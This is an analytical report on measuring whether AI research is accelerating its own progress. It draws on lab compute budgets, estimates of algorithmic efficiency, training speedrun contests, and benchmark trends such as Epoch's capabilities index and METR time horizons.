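The last line covers experiments, but also synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. If those other uses made up a quarter of that line, experiments alone would come to about $3.4 billion, or just under half of all compute spending.

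Whether training or experiments appears to use more compute can depend on how "training" is defined. According to the press report behind Whitfill and Wu's data, OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research, but this could still be consistent with a final-run share of 9.6%. If the report describes the same $5 billion, "training" took $3.75 billion of it, and less than $0.5 billion of that went to final runs. The other $3.3 billion or so would then have gone to large runs that did not directly produce a released model, some of which were experiments by any reasonable definition.

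The final-run figures are also rough. To estimate the cost of a run, Denain and Wu divide the number of operations by what a chip can do in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations costs about $12 million to $56 million. One product can also change a small company's final-run share. Excluding the Hailuo family of video models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, though the lower figure is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

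Spending shares also overstate how much computation goes into experiments. Chips sit idle between trial runs, and jobs fail or need debugging, but engineers keep the chips busy during a final run. If experiments used chips half as intensively, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of operations rather than 9.6%.

### How much a laboratory could move to research

Even with a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory could speed up its research by taking chips from its customers. Based on its budget, Anthropic's research compute would have risen about 1.5-fold if it had moved every customer chip to research in the first half of 2026. The pace of research would then have risen by about 20% with a weight of 0.45 on compute, as in the Greenblatt formula that Kwa used, or by about 32% with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds. For OpenAI in 2024, the equivalent gains are about 16% and 25%.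 A laboratory could do this only once, and it would lose its revenue.

A developer probably could not move all of its inference chips to research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control that capacity and so may be unable to use it for research. Anthropic pays for this compute and counts it as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and recorded only a fifth of the revenue, so its inference share looks smaller than it would under Anthropic's method.

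Research, training and internal use took between 52% and 56% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and between 66% and 73% a year later, according to its accounts. The ranges depend on how much free access cost. Serving costs rose 2.3-fold while the research part rose about fivefold. Lambert had predicted instead that research would take a falling share of compute as customers took more.

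Anthropic also gave up a lot of revenue by making that choice. It earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, and it told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". It evidently values additional research compute highly. But a company with competitors needs better models just to keep its customers, so the choice does not show that Anthropic expects an intelligence explosion. The research share also includes compute for the agents its own staff run, as noted in the earlier objection to Lambert's test.

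The gain could be larger if the laboratory used the customers' chips to run research agents. If agents take 5% of Anthropic's research compute, the customers' chips could run about eleven times as many agents. Whether that many would be useful if the number of experiments stayed the same depends on how well labour can replace compute.

### What cheaper AI labour should do to the budget

Agents and experiments compete for the same chips. When software improves, an hour on a chip buys more research labour, so labour gets cheaper relative to experiments. A laboratory will use more of it, but whether it spends a larger share of its budget on it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Rewriting Whitfill and Wu's equation in terms of spending gives this rule:

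spending on experiments ÷ spending on labour = constant × (price of experiments ÷ price of labour)^(1−σ)

If σ is below 1, labour is a poor replacement for experiments, so the laboratory soon has all the labour it can use and spends most of the money it saves on more experiments. If σ is above 1, the laboratory replaces experiments with cheap labour, and the share it spends on agents grows. The table shows a laboratory that starts by spending equally on experiments and agents.

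| σ | Experiments' share when labour costs half as much | A tenth as much | A hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 24% | 9% |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate) | 25% | 3% | under 1% |

The rival views about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, can be told apart sooner by how laboratories divide their budgets than by the pace of progress. The views predict nearly the same speed of progress when labour doubles, but if the price of labour halves, the budget shares predicted by σ of 0.5 and 1 differ by nine points. Even this test could not distinguish between values in Davidson's preferred range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, until labour was far cheaper.

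Labour spending has to include salaries as well as agents, because spending on agents rises while they take over people's work, whatever the value of σ. This has been happening at OpenAI. Internal coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold in the six months to July, so it must have started below 1%, and it grew mostly because the agents became worth using.

### How much research agents cost now

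By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. In a post about OpenAI's chart, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the line was near zero in February, stayed at about $150 through June and July, and then climbed steeply. His best guess at the cause was that staff had gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. In October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

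These figures allow a rough guess at the agents' share of research compute. If 2,000 researchers each use an average of $2,000 a day at customer prices, 250 days a year, the total is $1 billion. If research takes the same share of OpenAI's $50 billion as it did in 2024, the agents account for about 3% of research compute. OpenAI's own cost is probably well below the customer price, so the true share could be under 1%.

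If agents' share of research compute doubled every month, it would reach half within about four to seven months from either starting point, so its growth has to slow soon. If the share settled at a tenth while agents kept getting cheaper and more capable, that would suggest that experiments are the bottleneck. If agents took most of the compute and progress did not slow, that would seriously weaken the objection about compute.

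Cunningham and colleagues offer another use for the same number. They already use an input's share of spending as its weight in research effort, and for agents they multiply that share by an estimate of how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. That estimate, which they call γ, implies that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 16% to 35% more copies:

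research effort gained per index point = γ × agents' share of research spending, with γ between 0.15 and 0.3

On this formula, agents would have to take between half and all of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At a 3% share, each point would add less than 1% to research effort, far below the 9% drawn from staff surveys.

At least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The staff may have overestimated their gains, or the laboratories may be using far fewer agents than would be worthwhile, in which case the share reflects what managers believe rather than what agents can do. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it comes from a 2023 comparison of older models and is a ratio of results from studies that used different tasks. It would also be too low if Tadepalli is right that more copies of a worse model cannot substitute for a better one.

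### Why the budget may mislead

Customer demand is the most obvious complication. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry is not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with capital spending near $700 billion a year. A laboratory may therefore cut its research share because customers are paying well, and raise it again when new chips arrive, without any change in how useful research compute is. The split of research compute between agents and experiments is a better measure, because serving customers takes compute from both.

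Laboratories also can't quickly change when their chips arrive. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term compute usually costs more. Its compute bill in any quarter therefore reflects forecasts made a year or more earlier, some of which underestimated customer demand. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year, so the split in the prospectus may already be out of date.

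A laboratory can reassign its own chips quickly, though. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI interprets the shift as a sign that compute stays valuable and is put to other uses. If so, year-old contracts limit a laboratory's total compute more than they limit how it divides that compute.

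Reinforcement learning blurs the categories because most of its compute goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference even though it is counted as training in the accounts. Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming that such runs use a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does. Research agents blur the categories further. When an agent writes and debugs an experiment, its own running time is labour and the trial it launches is experiment compute, but a laboratory could also train the next model on a record of the session. Anthropic's figure for training, research and internal use combines all of these, and may include use by staff who do no research.

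The test also depends on whether trial runs must grow with the largest models, the same assumption that reversed Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ.

### A bottleneck or a reserve

If these problems were solved and experiments turned out to take most of a laboratory's research compute, skeptics could call that proof of a bottleneck, because laboratories would not keep spending billions of dollars a year on experiments that clever researchers could do without. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as use of its coding agent rose. If cheaper labour makes researchers want more experiments, labour and compute look like complements, though the record may also reflect the large growth in OpenAI's compute.

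Some people who expect fast progress accept that experiment compute will be a bottleneck. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter wrote that it will "obviously" be a major one, and that AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's later model assume this. The post's author replied that the useful question is how much the bottleneck matters.

If much of the same share of compute goes to failed jobs, badly chosen trials and idle time, better researchers could get far more from it. For example, if experiments use their chips half as well as final runs do, closing that gap would double the useful computing in experiments and, with a weight of 0.45 on compute, make research about 37% faster. That gain can be made only once, but choosing better experiments has no such obvious limit, and Davidson expects very capable AI researchers to do this.

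Companies behind the frontier offer a partial test of the second reading. They can learn from others which ideas work, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But MiniMax's share is no higher than OpenAI's when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai, another company behind the frontier, spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

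If followers did need much less experimentation, that would show that good information can replace compute, at least when someone else has already produced the information. An automated researcher at the frontier would have to produce it by thinking. A more direct measurement would compare, across generations of agents, how much compute a laboratory uses for each improvement that reaches a released model. A steady fall for improvements of similar size would favour the reserve, while a level or rising figure despite far more agent labour would favour the bottleneck.

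OpenAI may already have some of the data. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training jobs and then restored it with tight restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Comparing what its teams achieved before, during and after those weeks would be a rough version of a trial that takes compute away, because researchers were also adapting to new rules.

### Figures that nobody publishes

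Besides the missing figure for research agents, Cunningham and colleagues found no series of research spending over time that would show how any share had changed. These are the disclosures that would make the test usable:

- Research compute for agents and for experiments as separate amounts, every quarter, at cost and not at customer prices.
- Salaries of research staff, since the labour side of the comparison includes people.
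- The compute behind each final run, including reinforcement learning, with the same definition from year to year.
- The size of experiments relative to the largest run, which would help to settle what counts as an experiment.
- An index of the prices that laboratories pay, because compute gets cheaper every year while wages do not.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published how they split their compute. Google DeepMind's total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it was equivalent to between about 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource and does not explain how it decides who gets it. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it will have to report its total spending regularly, but accounting rules don't require it to separate spending on agents from spending on experiments.

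## Whether algorithmic efficiency is improving faster

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given score. It comes closer to measuring the output of AI research than compute budgets do, since those measure an input. If AI systems were improving AI software faster and faster, efficiency would grow by a larger factor each year, even on a fixed stock of chips. Benchmark scores are a less direct sign because they also rise when a company trains a bigger model. A lasting rise in the growth rate of efficiency would therefore be the most direct evidence of a software feedback loop, although it would not prove that AI caused the rise.

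### How researchers estimate the rate

Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much compute each model's training took, how well the model scores and when it came out. Researchers can pick one score and track the least compute needed to reach it over time, or fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Both methods are limited because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy.

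Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a model to more than 200 results on two tests of text prediction. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is the source of the often-cited figure that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. They then used this equation:

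C = k × ln(F) + b

Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with training compute (k) from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained several sizes of each with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and software quality (b) rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. This implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Using k from only the first or second Llama generation gives a factor of five or four, but using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and they could not explain the difference.

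The technical governance team at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drew trend lines through the models that reached each score with the least compute. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 per year as a median across score levels, and by a factor of about 60 as a weighted average.

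Two other groups trained models themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 on small models and extrapolated the results. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The last row of the table is Anson Ho's personal best guess, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

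| Source | Basis | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× | not given |
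| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Even the first interval is probably too narrow, because newer data widened it to a range of 1.5 to 64 times. Ho's figures rose from 3 to 6 to 10 in order of publication, but this may not show an acceleration, because the later figures also cover work done after the main training run and use benchmarks that companies train for. The small experiments came out around the same time and gave lower figures.

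MIRI's full post has the closest thing to a comparison over time. Restricting the data to models released since July 2024 raised the median only from 16× to 17× a year, and the weighted average from 57× to 71×. The two samples overlap heavily, so this check could miss a modest change, but it shows no sign of a large one.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing score with less compute. Frontier progress is how far a laboratory can surpass the best existing model by improving its software while using the same compute. An explosion depends on frontier progress, which is harder to measure because it requires guessing the results of experiments nobody ran, such as running a 2012 algorithm with today's compute.

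Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers learn from the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, and the method does not produce a model that surpasses the teacher.

Catch-up estimates are also sensitive to individual models. In MIRI's data, the yearly gain is twofold at one score level and 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Anthropic was more efficient than xAI, not because software improved that much in a week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1's largest model, as a critic suggested, still left the median yearly gain at 16-fold and the average at 44-fold.

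The post also included a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index MIRI used, after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. MIRI expected a model to reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute by 29 September 2026, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. MIRI's 80% interval ran from a half to a two-hundredth, so most outcomes would be consistent with both the old rate and a much faster one.

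### How big a change would be visible

If software progress doubled its pace, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. That is still within the range of 1 to 50, so nobody could detect the doubling by comparing one study's estimate with another's. Starting from a sixfold gain, software would have to improve 2.2 times as fast to leave that range.

This method measures a change in the rate of software progress more reliably than the rate itself, because much of the error cancels when it is applied both before and after the change. If the yearly rise in capability on Ho and colleagues' scale went from about 0.55 to 1.1 while compute grew as before, all of the extra 0.55 would come from software. Software would then be improving 2.4 times as fast as before using the k from Llama 3.1, and 3.1 times as fast using the k from Llama 2. The two values of k give estimates of the yearly gain that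 differ fivefold, but estimates of the acceleration that differ by only about 30%.

The remaining problem is scatter, because some models are far more efficient than others released in the same month. If s is the typical scatter around the trend in natural logarithms, and n models come out over T years, then:

standard error of the new growth rate ≈ s × √12 ÷ (T × √n)

The next table assumes that outsiders get usable compute estimates for ten relevant models a year and already know that the old rate was exactly threefold. A change counts as visible if it is at least twice its standard error.

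| New pace of software progress | New yearly gain | Months to see it, if models scatter by a factor of 1.5 | Months, if by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old | 5.2× | 17 | 32 |
| 2 times | 9× | 10 | 20 |
| 3 times | 27× | 7 | 13 |
| 4 times | 81× | 5 | 10 |

The wider scatter is a reasonable assumption, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. The old rate is also uncertain, so detecting an acceleration would take longer in every case. Quicker detection brings false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a method that caught a doubling of capability growth within two to three months also reported an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none.

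A full explosion would be easy to see. In comments on his post, Ho proposed testing whether training efficiency improves more than 100,000-fold within a year. The post gives such a gain a probability of about 15%. A gain that large would be about ten times the historical pace and far above every range in the first table.

A weak feedback loop could go unnoticed for years. The pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency would take about nine years to double on Davidson and Houlden's middle values, starting from threefold growth a year and without the jump that full automation would bring.

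### What falling prices can show

Prices are public and updated often, so they might show a change sooner. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score falls five- to tenfold a year. The fall is about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware and counting only open models, which limits the effect of competition.

Prices per token fall much faster than prices per task. MIRI's median decline is 37-fold a year, and its weighted average is 82-fold. The rates differ mainly because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 37-fold and the price per task only five- to tenfold, models must be using roughly four to seven times as many tokens per task. The price per task is the better measure, since a researcher or a research agent needs the task done.

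Even that price depends on profit margins. With a margin like Anthropic's, a company could in principle cut its prices nearly sevenfold with no technical progress. A chip shortage could hide real progress by keeping prices up.

Tadepalli is reassured that the hardware-adjusted price trend nearly matches the training trend, and uses both to set a baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the match is a coincidence, and that inference gets cheaper mainly because developers distil ever better frontier models into small ones, which is catch-up progress. Prices for open models on a fixed set of tasks can therefore support other evidence that the number of AI researchers a chip can run is growing faster, but they are poor evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

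### Gains that appear only with more compute

The historical threefold rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold gain in small models, even after adding published estimates for methods they had not tested. They explain the gap by arguing that the most important inventions help more as training runs grow.

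In experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the advantage of even an early Transformer grows to about 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which researchers call Chinchilla scaling, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The factor of 2.6, which does not depend on scale, amounts to only about 9% a year.

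If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, a company that scales its training runs twice as fast will appear to improve its algorithms about twice as fast, even if it invents nothing. An apparent break in the trend may therefore reflect only faster scaling. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which only part of the network handles each word. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two.

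Cunningham and colleagues put the extreme case, in which software gains stop when the chips run out, into a formula. Capability is training compute T multiplied by algorithm quality A, but only while A is smaller than T:

capability = T × min(A, T)

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute.

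The evidence for scale dependence is an extrapolation. The LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might also look for methods that suit its scale.

Better data may offer another way around the limit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, against 3.7 times for better model recipes. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, well short of the 44 times expected if the gains multiplied. Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could test many such data improvements by training small models on different datasets. But careful selection matters most for small models, and most of these datasets are selected from the same scrape of the web.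 Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow an explosion without stopping it.

After considering this evidence, Ho thought an explosion less likely than before, though still possible. His higher estimate of software progress raises the apparent returns to research, but some of that progress may be due to growth in training compute. The effects of software and compute remain hard to separate because frontier training runs are still growing about fivefold a year, according to the November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

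### Public training contests

Speed contests hold the hardware fixed. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which anyone may submit code that trains a small language model to a set standard on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives intermediate times, which show that progress was uneven.

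| Period | Record at start and end | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 3 minutes | about 58× |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | about 1× |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 3 to 1.43 minutes | about 3× |

The first burst came largely from adding known techniques to unoptimised code. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) reports a similar burst in a newer contest for models that handle tables of data, where training time fell from 74 minutes to 0.92. The pick-up after July 2025 coincides with better coding agents, but it could equally reflect more contestants or a few good ideas. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts the underlying rate of improvement at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed. A 31-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 gives the same annual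 rate.

The contest uses a model with only 124 million parameters, so it misses gains that appear only in larger models. However, it lets researchers track the cost of each improvement. METR (2026) estimates that cutting training time by a further 1% takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour, so halving it at that price would cost about $175,000. If contestants or their agents began to find each further 1% with less total effort, that would be early evidence of rising returns to research.

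Agents have now set records too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents worked on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model during training. The best agent cut training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost perhaps $21,000 to $42,000 at ordinary rental prices. At METR's rate, people would charge about $5,000 for a 2% gain, although that figure leaves out their compute and comes from a different version of the contest.

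## Whether public measures of frontier models show a change of pace

Benchmark scores are a less direct sign of a software feedback loop than algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders can track them across releases because measuring them requires only access to the models. A loop strong enough to matter should eventually make the scores of released models rise faster.

### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest public series. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90% in the pace. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

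The pace has barely changed since then. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose at about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, it rose at about 16. Most individual scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so a difference of one point a year is within the measurement error.

One higher score comes from late 2026, when Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, put the best model at 174, seven points above Astra within four months. That is only a few points above the earlier trend, since a steady gain of 16 points a year from GPT-5 would reach about 172 by the end of December. The scale may also have shifted. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's earlier table gives it 126, and the index now combines more than 50 benchmarks, up from about 40.

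### The break in 2024

The only lasting trend break in the public record came in 2024. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In December, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without this training scored 135.2. That 7.5-point gap equals more than a year of progress at the 6 points a year Epoch AI measures for non-reasoning models.

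AI tools probably did not cause the break, since Anthropic's code records and METR's first trial suggest they were not yet much help. The break therefore shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI speeding up its own development. A similar break in 2026 or 2027 could have a similar cause.

The later pace is about two to five times the earlier one, depending on the baseline. Epoch's baseline of 8 points a year includes models going back to December 2021, though Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The baseline of 6 points a year comes from following non-reasoning models into early 2025. The table implies only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models when it was released. According to Epoch AI, growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only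 40%, in October 2024.

The faster pace might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that compute for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total training compute because it started as a small share, but that it can grow no faster than the total once its share is large. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old rate, or about two extra years of progress.

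Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than the post assumed, or something else may have made up for its fading gains. Naam's September essay suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. If so, AI could be providing real help even though the trend is steady. A steady trend is therefore evidence against a feedback loop that is already running away, but weak evidence against a modest one.

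### METR's time horizons

Over the long run, the length of task that models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months. METR's fits from January 2026, after it added longer tasks, give a doubling time of 89 to 131 days for recent models, depending on the starting year. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists these task lengths for the leading models, and the last column here is calculated from his figures.

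| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | about 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 3 months |

The last step looks like a further acceleration, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the low end, slower than the long-run trend, and about six weeks at the high end. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

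The noise comes from saturation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend line through them. METR got around this by putting tasks that take humans anywhere from a second to many hours on one scale. But the method still needs tasks that the best model fails, and by spring 2026 METR had few left. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the range, roughly 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with those tasks.

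Forecasters have filled the gap by calculating time horizons from capability scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, which agrees with METR's recent trend. Todd similarly used Anthropic's internal index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. But these horizons are not a separate measurement of pace, because they are calculated from the indexes.

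Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. In late 2025, then, the 50% figure set a record while the 80% figure showed little progress. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, passes on METR's rule of thumb that models always complete about a third of tasks at the 50% mark, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. More attempts therefore help only with the middle group.

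In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus in 2025 praised the care METR took with its tasks but objected to the premise of its chart, that a task's difficulty can be measured by how long it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this premise on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for the models, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

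This correction seems to strengthen the case for the 2024 break. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best models were in the range where doublings are easier, yet their horizons grew slowly, which suggests that ability was growing very slowly. Horizons then doubled faster even though each doubling was harder. The correction doesn't make the readings above 16 hours any more reliable.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, covers a narrower skill and reported results on cyber tasks above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview, which Todd singles out for its hacking abilities, came out the same spring, so the cyber results and the jump in other scores may largely reflect one model. Hacking is also a good target for reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check whether a break-in succeeded.

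### Was Mythos a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd reported that Mythos Preview was about on trend on Epoch's index, at an estimated 161, but represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. A commenter on his post pointed out that the 161 was converted from Anthropic's scores, because Epoch had not published one. Both figures therefore rest on the same data.

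Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly ahead of other companies' models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 within weeks. Epoch's published scores can be used to make each comparison separately, and to track Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and larger Opus models individually.

| Models | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
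| Best from any company | o1-mini to GPT-5, September 2024 to August 2025 | 15 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, August 2025 to September 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic's best | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, February to November 2025 | 11 | Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, November 2025 to June 2026 | 23 |
| Opus only | Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, May to November 2025 | 14 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, November 2025 to July 2026 | 18 |
| Sonnet only | Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, May 2025 to February 2026 | 13 | Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, February to June 2026 | 10 |

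Anthropic's best public models improved about twice as fast in the later period. Part of that was catching up, since Opus 4.5 was three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it came out and Fable 5 held the record. The speedup mostly disappears within the Opus and Sonnet lines, as one would expect if much of the jump came from a new, larger class of model. This is only suggestive, because rates over a few months could easily be wrong by five points a year or more and Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

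Todd considered a fluke, a late catch-up or an unusually large training run more plausible explanations than either general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks or research greatly sped up by AI. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Todd also cited Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers only about 1.6 times as productive. He converted this into progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is far too little to produce six months of progress in two.

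The arithmetic supports the explanation based on model size. Mythos scored about six points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's scale, while two months of ordinary progress would have added about two and a half. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, less than one extra doubling would account for the remaining three and a half points. Training a model five times as large would normally take more than two doublings.

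Wiblin notes that although Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research, scores rose at the old rate again over the next two months, up to the release of its successor. He expects a similar jump whenever a company trains a new largest model, perhaps every year or two. He also warns that two data points two months apart cannot settle the matter, and says another fast release would be a big deal.

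Todd had named some tests in advance. One was whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success on METR's tasks. According to Naam, it reached four hours, short of that mark but about four times the horizon Todd gave for Opus 4.6. Another was whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are all within about a point of a line rising 15 points a year from GPT-5, so they were not above trend.

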